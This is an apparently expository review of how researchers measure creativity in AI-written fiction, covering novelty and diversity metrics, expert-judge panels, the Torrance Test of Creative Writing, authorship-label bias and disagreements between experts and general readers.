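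In a small follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each, and four of the writers annotated them. The odds that an expression was creative were about half those for human text (odds ratios of 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude). Roughly 23 in every 1,000 of the models' expressions were creative, compared with 44 in human writing. The confidence intervals run from about 0.28 to 0.94, so the true gap could be large or slight. More novel expressions again seemed to fit less well in both models' text, but the association was not significant. Both models' training data are secret, so their n-gram novelty is hard to estimate. Newer models have since replaced both.

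One response to the problem is to score novelty and quality separately and multiply them. A phrase with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 then gets 0.09, while one with 0.4 and 0.8 gets 0.32. Wang and colleagues define creativity this way. When they tested methods for making models more creative, most increased novelty without consistently improving quality on the most unusual tasks. The product is only as reliable as the quality score, though, and their quality scores for writing came from another language model.

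### Variety across many stories

Novelty against existing text doesn't guarantee variety across a model's responses, or the reverse. A story can be unlike anything on the web and still be nearly identical to the next forty stories by the same model. Wang and colleagues note that larger models score higher in studies measuring novelty against web text, but lower in studies measuring variety across a model's responses.

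The usual measure of variety starts with the average similarity between each text and all the others in its group:

average similarity of text i = sum of its similarities to the other texts / (n − 1)

Suppose three stories about lighthouses have similarities of 0.9 (A and B), 0.3 (A and C) and 0.5 (B and C). Each story's average similarity to the other two is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. The group average is 0.57, and subtracting it from 1 gives a diversity of 0.43.

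*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) traces concern about similarity among AI-assisted stories to several studies from 2024. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative individually, but the stories were more alike as a group. A 2026 study by Li, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when people and GPT-4 Turbo wrote stories in stages. Some chains of contributors were all human, some were all machine, and in others people took a single role. Readers rated each story's creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it.

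| Who did the work | Rated creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.35 | 0.53 |
| Model only | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| Model, with people reviewing | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| Model, with people revising | 4.54 | 0.40 |

The figures for the mixed groups are for the final versions. Stories written by the model and reviewed by humans had the highest average rating and almost the lowest diversity. In two of the all-machine chains, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for his lost daughter, and the stories differ mainly in his background. A reader who sees only one of them may well find it inventive, and because readers scored each story separately, a repeated plot couldn't lower a story's rating.

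Li, Hu and colleagues compared only stories written from the same prompt, and used the same four prompts for every group. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) points out that stories may resemble each other because of a shared prompt as well as the models' habits. In Li, Hu and colleagues' comparison, the prompt can't explain why the machine stories were more alike than the human ones, because both were written from the same prompts.

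High diversity isn't always a merit. One human draft ignored its prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person rewrote it as a story about an AI becoming conscious, which was closer to the prompt, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Some of the human diversity may therefore have come from writers ignoring the prompt. Measured diversity can also rise when a model paraphrases without changing the plot, and the researchers think this explains a small increase as the model revised its own work. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one might produce more varied stories.

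In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and let people work with it as they liked. In one of their two experiments, 200 people spent up to five minutes planning a story of 250 to 350 words and then wrote it, half of them with the model's help. The model's first full drafts were strikingly alike, and many began with "I woke up". People changed these drafts a good deal, and the finished stories were much more varied.

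In the finished stories, the difference in word overlap between assisted and unassisted writing had almost disappeared, but the assisted stories were still more similar to one another by most of the embedding measures. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people had varied the wording more than the underlying narrative and style. Participants who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, but they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with. Everyone planned their story before the model was available, so the experiment does not measure any similarity that comes from asking a model for the idea.

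Embedding scores can show that a group of stories is unusually similar, but not whether readers would notice or mind. To find out, researchers would have to give judges several stories from the same source and ask about the set as a whole.

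## Panels of expert judges

Expert judges can notice faults that word counts can't detect, such as an unearned ending or a character who exists only to deliver a message. But they cost far more than a computer program and often disagree with one another. Researchers who rely on experts have to choose them, hide who wrote the texts, decide which other texts the experts will read, and combine their verdicts, and each choice can change the result.

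### Agreement as the standard

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the best-known procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique, from the late 1970s. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) explains that the technique uses two definitions of creativity. The theoretical definition, like most in research, is novelty and appropriateness. Under the practical definition, a product is creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is.

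Amabile's practical definition of creativity doesn't require objective criteria. Nobody can list the features that make a story creative, and a list that suited readers in 1920 might not suit readers now. Amabile assumes that people who know a field have absorbed its standards, even if they can't state them. Researchers therefore don't define creativity for the judges or train them to agree. If they did, high agreement might show only that the judges had followed instructions.

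The judges work alone, and each reads the texts in a different random order. If they all read the same story last, when they were tired, they might all mark it down, which would look like real agreement. The judges compare the texts with one another, not with the greatest works in the field. When researchers use the technique on a new kind of task, they also ask for ratings of technical skill and aesthetic appeal, to check that the creativity ratings don't just reflect those qualities.

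Researchers apply these rules loosely. In *A Scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) describe studies with from two to more than a hundred judges, and rating scales with three to ten points. In one dataset, each judge appears to have made 3,564 ratings. Nobody can compare that many items with one another, so those judges must have relied on some standard of their own.

Studies also differ on who counts as an expert. Amabile's group at first spoke of experts but later asked only for familiarity with the field, because children and adults from many backgrounds had rated paper collages reliably. Hennessey and colleagues now recommend judges with at least as much expertise as the people who made the work. But more expertise doesn't always help. In one study they describe, students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity among each student's three artworks, but professional artists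 did not.

### Ratings, forced choices and written reasons

A rating scale lets a judge show whether one story is slightly better than another or far better, but a strict judge's 2 may mean the same as a generous judge's 4. A forced choice between two stories avoids this problem because each judge only has to pick the better one. But it loses information, because a judge who finds both stories bad still has to choose one, and the winner gets the same credit as an excellent story would. Ranking several stories has the same drawback.

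Yes-or-no tests are simpler still. A judge might decide whether the lighthouse story's ending feels earned. A "no" gives researchers a specific fault to look into, but a story that barely passes gets the same mark as one that passes easily.

Many studies also ask judges to explain their decisions. An explanation can show that two people failed a story for different reasons, or that one of them misread it. But it may not accurately describe how the judge decided, since people can decide first and look for reasons afterwards.

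### What more judges add

Most studies average the ratings of several judges. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges, which serves as the reliability of a single rating. If r is 0.30, the average of three judges has a reliability of 0.90/1.60, or 0.56. With ten judges it is 3.00/3.70, or 0.81. Averaging partly cancels out the judges' individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common. The gain shrinks as the panel grows, so going from ten judges to twelve would raise the reliability by less than 0.03.

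Researchers using Amabile's technique usually treat a reliability of 0.70 as acceptable. If a single judge's reliability (r) is 0.30, a panel needs six judges to reach that level under the Spearman-Brown formula, and it needs more if the ratings are less consistent. In *CLIN*, the study of short Persian texts, the average creativity rating of five people had a reliability of only 0.49. The same formula gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one person, so it would take 13 such people to reach 0.70.

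A panel's reliability rises with its size, so figures from panels of different sizes aren't directly comparable. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had 10 poets and 106 college students rate more than 200 poems. According to Cseh and Jeffries, reliability was 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets, but only 0.53 for students in a group of ten. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that is roughly 0.33 for a single poet and 0.10 for a single student.

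Cseh and Jeffries warn that a large panel can make judges seem to agree more than they do. The 0.94 means that another 106 similar students would probably produce much the same average ratings, although any two of them might barely agree.

An average can also hide real disagreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites researchers who argue that low agreement about creative work often reflects lasting differences between people rather than careless rating. If half a panel loves the lighthouse story and half hates it, the story gets the same average as one that everybody finds passable. A magazine editor choosing a story would want to know which had happened.

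### Why agreement can't settle validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Hennessey and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for panels of expert judges, because they define a product as highly creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. This makes sense if creativity means recognition by a particular field at a particular time. It is less convincing if we want to know whether a story contains a new idea or will still move readers in 20 years, because judges can all make the same mistake.

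Suppose ten critics associate long similes with chatbots and mark down every story that contains one. Their average rating could be very reliable, because the reliability formula measures how much the critics agree, whether they agree out of shared prejudice or shared insight. Adding ten more critics with the same prejudice would raise the reliability without making the ratings more valid.

Teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea rated collages and stories by local children, and teachers within each country agreed closely. Panels of judges can therefore produce consistent ratings in all four countries, but these results don't show whether teachers from different countries would agree about the same story.

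### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues combined expert judgment with a checklist. They started from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which sets tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object and scores the answers on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight writers and writing teachers suggested 126 ways to assess these qualities in a short story. The researchers grouped these into 14 yes-or-no tests, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

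Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with a master's degree in the subject. The stories came in groups of four, each with one story from *The New Yorker* and three that models wrote from a one-sentence summary of its plot. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers asked the models up to 20 times to lengthen each draft, until it was within 200 words of the original.

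The experts read the four stories in each group in shuffled order, without the authors' names, and didn't know that exactly one was by a human. They gave a written reason for every answer, then ranked the four stories and guessed who had written each. Each session took 2 to 2.5 hours and paid $80. Three experts read each group, for a total of 36 sessions, 2,016 answers and $2,880. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers and the agreement between experts, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges.

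| Subject of the test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 22 | 33 | 56 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Pacing | 8 | 53 | 61 | 94 | 0.39 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 8 | 50 | 58 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Metaphor, idiom and allusion | 6 | 36 | 14 | 89 | 0.37 |
| Ending | 8 | 19 | 33 | 92 | 0.48 |
| Balance of action and inner life | 17 | 19 | 36 | 92 | 0.32 |
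| Range of perspectives | 8 | 17 | 19 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 11 | 19 | 31 | 89 | 0.39 |
| Original form | 3 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 0.41 |
| Freedom from cliché | 3 | 44 | 19 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Original theme | 0 | 19 | 11 | 75 | 0.66 |
| Believable sensory world | 17 | 42 | 58 | 94 | 0.33 |
| Character development | 8 | 17 | 17 | 61 | 0.31 |
| Subtext | 3 | 11 | 6 | 89 | 0.66 |
| Average | 9 | 28 | 30 | 85 | 0.41 |

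The experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of the 36 sessions. When the researchers had language models apply the same tests, the models' answers bore almost no relation to the experts'. All three models that wrote stories are long out of date, so the verdict on their writing is only of historical interest. The expansion may also have made their stories worse. Several experts complained that machine stories repeated themselves or kept delaying the ending, as we might expect when a model has lengthened a draft many times.

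Coherence was among the qualities the experts agreed on least, as it was for the online workers who rated the HANNA stories. The experts agreed much more on whether a story had an original theme or any subtext. Their average kappa of 0.41 is higher than the 0.17 that *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites from 48 studies of manuscript reviewers, but those reviewers were probably comparing work of more similar quality.

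The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call strong agreement. Much of this agreement may come from the large differences between sources. On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed 11.9 tests, Claude's 4.2, GPT-4's 3.9 and GPT-3.5's 1.2. If the experts agreed only on these averages, and their counts for stories from the same source varied at random with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests, the correlation would still be about 0.68. The published correlation is therefore weak evidence that the experts would agree on which of two good stories is better.

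A writer or developer can act on the experts' written reasons more easily than on a score of 4 out of 14. For example, experts who failed a machine story for lack of subtext explained that its characters stated their feelings outright and spoke as if to inform the reader.

### A novelist against GPT-4

In the Torrance study, the *New Yorker* writers invented their own plots, while the models worked from summaries. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) gave a novelist and a model the same task. Patricio Pron, who won Spain's Alfaguara Prize in 2019, and GPT-4 Turbo each made up 30 titles for imaginary films. Each then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles. Pron wrote his in Spanish, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote one set in Spanish and another in English.

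Six critics and literary scholars rated the 180 texts from 0 to 3 on each criterion. Three read both writers in Spanish. The other three, who were bilingual, read Pron in Spanish and GPT-4 in English. Pron scored higher on every criterion, including attractiveness, originality, creativity, suitability for an anthology and having a voice of one's own. He mostly received 2s and 3s, while GPT-4 mostly received 0s and 1s. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score, and 1.70 for originality of style, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish.

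GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times (about 3% of its ratings), but no two judges gave it to the same text. This result is also dated. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred human imitations of an author to a model's, but further training the model on that author's complete works reversed their preference.

GPT-4's average score for originality of style was 57% higher when it wrote from Pron's titles than from its own. Its scores for an attractive theme, suitability for an anthology and voice also rose significantly, but its creativity score did not. The judges always saw the title, so a good one may have improved their opinion of the text. However, they rated Pron's own synopses no higher under his titles than under GPT-4's, which counts against that explanation. Pron told the researchers that he disliked GPT-4's titles and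 tried to take them in completely different directions.

The criteria were less independent than their number suggests. Originality and attractiveness correlated at 0.78, and each correlated with creativity at a little over 0.70. Some of this may be a halo effect, in which a judge who enjoys a text scores it higher on everything. Some must also come from combining the two writers' texts, since Pron's scored higher on all three criteria. Researchers could separate these explanations by calculating the correlations for each writer alone.

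### Published masterpieces and small samples

Amabile's rule against comparing work with the greatest in its field keeps everything else from ending up at the bottom of the scale. No GPT-3.5 story passed the Torrance test for an original theme, so the results can't show which came closest. A later model could improve a good deal and still fail most of the tests.

The magazine's editors had also chosen each *New Yorker* story from many others, and its author had probably revised it. Chakrabarty and colleagues took a single story from each model for each plot, expanded to length, without choosing the best of several. The comparison therefore shows how those models' ordinary output measured up to excellent published fiction, but not how it compared with most human writing. The researchers considered including amateur stories but found them hard and expensive to collect, partly because many people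 hired online already used language models for such tasks.

A large number of ratings can make a study look larger than it is. The 2,016 answers in the Torrance study concern only 12 human stories and 12 plots. *Pron vs Prompt* collected 7,200 assessments, but they compare one novelist with one model. Adding more critics would give a more precise estimate of how much critics prefer Pron to GPT-4 Turbo, but no information about other novelists. Researchers need more writers to generalise about human writing, even if each text then gets fewer judges.

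### Shared literary taste

Experts often learn their standards in similar places. Four of the ten Torrance judges taught at leading American institutions, and the two agents worked for a prominent US agency. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may reflect the Western, "highbrow" taste of the eight people who proposed them. One test rewards a range of perspectives, which could penalise a story told entirely from one character's point of view. Another requires an ending that feels natural and earned, which some playwrights deliberately avoid. A retelling of a myth could lose a mark for its traditional form.

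A panel chosen from several literary traditions might have lower reliability but give a fairer picture of a story's merits. Researchers could also compare the ratings of judges from each tradition to find out whether one group values the stories that another rejects.

Agreement may also depend on what the experts are reading. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) tested a set of questions for assessing very short Spanish stories. Literary experts agreed most about two pieces by an experienced author. The paper connects this to the author's skill, but with so few texts there could be other explanations, such as a subject or style that happened to suit the panel.

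### What judges believe about the author

Information about an author can affect how people judge the work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an experiment from 1975 in which someone retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a winner of the US National Book Award, and submitted it under another name. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised the style but turned the book down. Publishers also have to consider sales, so the rejection isn't clear evidence that the name changed anyone's opinion of the writing.

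In a controlled experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, undergraduates rated the creativity of collages by children and adults. One group was told the artists' true ages, another was given the ages reversed, and a third was given no information. Both groups that were given ages rated the collages as more creative than the third group did.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment on how labelling texts as human or machine-written affects judgments of their style. Haverals and Martin took 30 exercises from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 rewrite the basic story in the same 30 styles. The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, compared pairs of versions in the same style and chose the one that matched the style better. Each person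 judged five pairs, either all without labels, all with true labels or all with reversed labels.

| | Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know who had written them, but lost that preference when they did. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered GPT-4's share of the choices by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2, a total difference of 13.7 points. The bias was two and a half times as large in the language models as in people, and all 13 models had it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and the difference was 25.8 points.

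Some of the effect on people may come from fame, because the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the other said that GPT-4 had generated the text. The researchers repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar bias, but they tested only language models. The task was also to match a style rather than judge a story's quality. The study didn't compare experts with other readers, so the size of the bias in a panel of critics remains unknown.

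Authorship labels may influence people less when a text has to follow a rule they can check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Only 6 of 33 people chose this version when it was falsely labelled as human-written, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled correctly. Language models chose it more often under the false label (64%) than under the true one (29%), and some of their responses wrongly stated that the text had avoided the letter. The human results fit the idea that a checkable rule reduces the label's influence, but the samples are small.

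The models had to explain their choices, and their reasons often changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words under the true labels and called them excessive under the reversed ones. When a model discussed how well the texts followed a formal rule under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favouring the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% when it discussed clarity. Nobody asked the human participants for reasons, so we don't know whether theirs would also change with the labels.

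Not every study finds that labels affect ratings. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested labels on short fiction and found average ratings of 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for stories labelled as AI and 4.37 for stories with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the study had only about 250 participants in three groups, so the true gap between the human and AI labels could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, which rules out a large bias on these stories but not a modest one.

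Judges can guess who wrote a text even when it isn't labelled. The experts in *Pron vs Prompt* got better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they read more of them, so their later ratings were less blind than their earlier ones. Every English text the bilingual judges read was by GPT-4. They could have worked this out, but on average they identified authors no better than the other three judges.

Asking judges to guess the author, as both panels did, shows whether the blinding worked but not whether the guess affected the rating. A judge who thinks a machine wrote the lighthouse story may mark it down for that reason, but a judge who finds it dull may also conclude that a machine wrote it. Assigning authorship labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did, can separate these explanations.

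### When people and machines share the writing

In 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara held a student writing contest that allowed any use of AI. The head judge describes the contest in *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026). The three judges read 41 stories without knowing how the students had made them. Students wrote 16 of the stories entirely themselves, 4 were entirely machine-written, and 21 were a mixture. A mixed story won, and the four machine-written stories all finished in the middle.

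About half the entries were mixed, so a mixed story would have won about half the time by luck alone, and the result is little evidence that collaboration produces better fiction. The machine stories placed near the middle, whereas machine stories did very badly in the Torrance results. But the contest's entrants were mostly novices with less than a year's experience of creative writing, so the models had much weaker competition. There were also only four machine stories, and they came from different tools and prompts.

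All three judges felt certain that "Being Ashore is a Trap", a story about a detective among sea creatures, was written with a lot of AI. A student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without AI. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", which sounded more natural to Park, was written entirely by a machine. The judges didn't record a guess for every entry, so the contest doesn't establish Park's conclusion that telling the two kinds of writing apart is virtually impossible. In the Torrance study, experts attributed more than 80% of the stories by the two GPT models to AI. How hard it is to tell them apart probably depends on the model and on the human writing it is compared with, since a novice's odd phrasing can look like a machine's mistake.

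The judges scored the stories separately but departed from Amabile's rules by meeting beforehand to agree on guidelines, and again to discuss their lists before adding up the scores. Literary prizes often work this way, and discussion can bring out something one judge missed. But it also lets a persuasive judge influence the others, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

The label "mixed" covers very different ways of working. The winner, Rachel Chang, asked Claude what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built her plot on the answers. She drafted the story in Chinese and English, had Claude translate it and add description, then revised the result. Another student might have asked for a complete story and changed the names.

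Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each four endings. The first was the author's own. GPT-4 wrote the second from the opening alone and the third with detailed instructions. A person and GPT-4 wrote the fourth together: sometimes the person edited GPT-4's draft, and sometimes GPT-4 edited the person's. Fifty-eight readers, recruited for their background in literature or writing, ranked the endings of every story without knowing how each had been written.

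First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and last 1. Averaged over the stories, the collaborative endings scored 5.8 and the authors' own 5.6, while GPT-4's endings scored 5.4 when it had detailed instructions and 5.2 when it had only the opening. Only the gap between the highest and lowest averages was clearly larger than chance would explain, so the study doesn't show that collaboration improved on the original endings. Members of the research team also helped write the collaborative endings, and other writers might have done better or worse with the same tool.

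Readers disagreed most about the human endings, which some consistently ranked high and others low. The collaborative endings received fewer extreme scores. In later discussions, participants described the collaborative versions as polished but lacking originality. This point about originality is tentative, because only seven people took part in those discussions and the ranking asked only which ending was better.

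The average scores hide such disagreements among readers. An ending that half the readers rank first and half rank last gets 5.5 points, the same as one that half rank second and half rank third.

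## Where experts and general readers disagree

How readers judge machine-written stories often depends on their literary training. In several studies, people with a background in writing preferred the human stories, while people recruited online preferred the machine-written ones. But the two groups had usually read different texts, so differences between the texts could also explain the disagreement. Two later studies gave both groups the same texts.

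### Opposite verdicts on five-sentence stories

Ismayilzada and colleagues asked 60 people and 60 language models to write a story of at most five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", without using the obvious plot about posting a letter. They used four sets of cue words and kept 431 stories.

Two psychology graduate students, both with creative writing experience, served as the experts and rated all 431 stories. Another 96 people, recruited online, rated 273 of the stories, with five readers for each. Three language models also rated all 431. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

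| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Higher-rated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | Human, by 1.25 |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | Machine, by 1.19 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | Machine, by 1.85 |

(The 1.19 comes from unrounded averages.) The gap in the experts' ratings was even wider for effectiveness, at 3.87 for the human stories and 2.17 for the machine ones. The experts evidently thought the machine stories were less well made as well as less original.

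The stories suggest why readers could differ so much. The experts' favourite human story about petrol, diesel and a pump is a clumsily written joke in which the narrator meets the actor Vin Diesel at a gym and asks whether he has any siblings named after petrol. Their favourite machine story on the same words is a polished description of a rusted fuel pump among sunflowers, with a robin nesting in the nozzle, but almost nothing happens in it.

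The general readers said they could tell the two kinds of story apart because machine stories were wordy, shallow and far-fetched, while human ones were simpler, more relatable and more enjoyable. These comments fit poorly with their ratings. Perhaps they took elaborate language and magical events as signs of creativity, whether or not they liked them. The study didn't measure how much anyone enjoyed a story, so the ratings don't show that general readers would rather read the machine's work.

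### Originality or authorship?

To find out what each group was responding to, the researchers used a regression to predict its creativity ratings from six computed properties of the stories. These included the number of different words and semantic diversity, which is the average distance in meaning between a story and the others written from the same cue words. Each coefficient shows how much the rating tends to change as one property rises and the other five stay the same.

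| Property | Experts | General readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Novelty of word combinations | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Surprise between sentences | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The other two properties, vocabulary variety and sentence complexity, had coefficients of 0.09 or less in every group. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that experts respond to diverse and surprising content, while complex language may look creative to non-experts. But the number of different words mostly reflects length, and the machine stories were longer, so the general readers may simply have favoured longer stories.

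A more serious problem is that the regression pooled human and machine stories without including authorship as a factor. The machine stories were more alike in meaning than the human ones. Suppose the experts gave every human story a 4 and every machine story a 2. Semantic diversity would then predict their ratings well, even though they had ignored it. It would also predict the ratings of people who preferred machine stories, but with the opposite sign. The published coefficients for semantic diversity follow this pattern.

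Whether a human or a machine wrote a story could explain much of this pattern. If there were about as many human stories as machine ones, the published averages and spreads imply that authorship alone accounts for about 46% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 37% in the general readers' and 66% in the language models'. The researchers could check this by running the regression on only the human stories. If semantic diversity still predicted the experts' ratings, there would be much stronger evidence that the experts were responding to originality.

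The experts also read all 431 stories, while the general readers read about 14 each on average. The machine stories often repeated the same phrases and ideas. "In the heart of the" occurred 33 times in them, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories occurred twice. Among the machine stories about stamps, the one the experts rated highest is about a woman who discovers stamps that contain forbidden feelings, and the one they rated lowest is about a girl who collects stamps of feelings.

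Someone who reads every story will probably tire of an idea that recurs, while someone who reads 14 may meet it once and find it charming. Judges can hardly respond to semantic diversity unless they have read many of the other stories. The experts may therefore have judged differently partly because they had read more of the stories, and not because of their training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some general readers rate the whole collection and some experts rate only 14 stories.

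The experts also correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written 94% of the stories, so the blinding largely failed, and they may have marked down stories they recognised as machine-written. General readers were right 81% of the time and still rated the machine stories higher, so recognising a machine's work doesn't always lower a reader's opinion of it. Two experts are also too few to show how typical their preferences are of people with literary training. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest including professional writers in future.

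### Imitations of fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used 28 experts, a larger group with more literary training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who studied the same group, report that 27 had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing at a leading American university. The other had a PhD in English. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited online.

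The researchers chose a published passage by each of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Junot Díaz, and described its contents. For each passage, three of the experts wrote their own version of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from the description, 20 sample passages and notes on the style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

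In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe each one, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the passage from its description. They made a separate model for each author, at a median cost of $81.

Readers then compared human and machine versions without being told which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written version. To judge style, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to it. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no expert judged their own writing. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the machine version.

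| Comparison | Experts: odds ratio | Chose machine | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | Chose machine | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted model, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

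The odds ratios make these preferences look larger than they are. They divide the odds that a reader chose the machine's version by the odds that the reader chose the human one. In a forced choice, the second figure is the first turned upside down, so the division squares the odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

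If readers choose the machine's version 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds ratio is the square of that, about 5.4. This formula reproduces the percentages the paper gives for the fine-tuned models, and the percentages for the prompted models are estimates from the same formula. For the experts, a ratio of 0.13 means they chose the human version a little under three times as often as the machine's, although the paper describes their ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing.

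With prompted models, experts and general readers were 30 percentage points apart on quality, and one group preferred the human writing while the other preferred the machine's. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 12 points, and both groups then preferred the machine's writing. The experts preferred it only slightly, as the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio on quality corresponds to choosing the machine between 52% and 63% of the time. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's companion study, which had only 131 general readers and decided each pair by majority vote, the gap remaining after fine-tuning was not statistically significant.

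Fine-tuning the model was enough to change these experts' verdict, so they had no fixed preference for human writing. Bad taste alone also can't explain why general readers preferred machine writing, since the experts came to share that preference.

The comparison slightly favoured the fine-tuned models. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in these models' output, and regenerated any output that copied the original or left out part of the description. Readers saw at least some human versions with mistakes, such as "fanatasizing". The fine-tuned models also imitated fewer authors than the prompted ones, but this doesn't explain the change, because fine-tuning raised the machine's share of the quality choices for 24 of the 30 authors in both conditions.

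All the models date from 2024. The results for prompting may say little about current models, which might do better with the same instructions.

### How closely did each group read?

The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, the general readers' kappa was 0.08, meaning that two of them agreed little more often than by chance. Their 57% preference for machine-written text was slight, and they disagreed about almost every pair.

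The general readers' combined verdict still has some value. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 19 general readers a reliability of about 0.62, compared with 0.68 for three experts, whose kappa was 0.41. The large panel of general readers therefore ranked these pairs almost as consistently as the small panel of experts, which would not happen if the general readers were choosing at random.

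Some of the difference in agreement may come from how much effort each group made. The researchers paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. They asked both groups for written reasons and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But a pair could contain 900 words, which most people need several minutes to read, so a reader could skim both versions without being excluded. Paying some general readers at the experts' rate would show how much effort matters.

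The two groups' written reasons did differ. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers mostly praised writing that was clear and flowed well. Experts' explanations averaged 126 words, against 79 for general readers, and discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

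Experts and general readers had the same instructions for the quality question, which were to consider how well the ideas flowed, whether the writing was smooth and natural, and whether it achieved its goals. General readers who wrote about flow were therefore answering the question, and their comments don't show that they notice only the surface. The experts seem to have added standards of their own.

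### How much do clichés explain?

Clichés were one of the things the experts disliked. To count them, the researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each text, then counted only those that two of the researchers, working separately, both accepted. They then tested how far clichés explained the link between the experts' preferences and scores from Pangram, a program that detects machine writing. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link with prompted models. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

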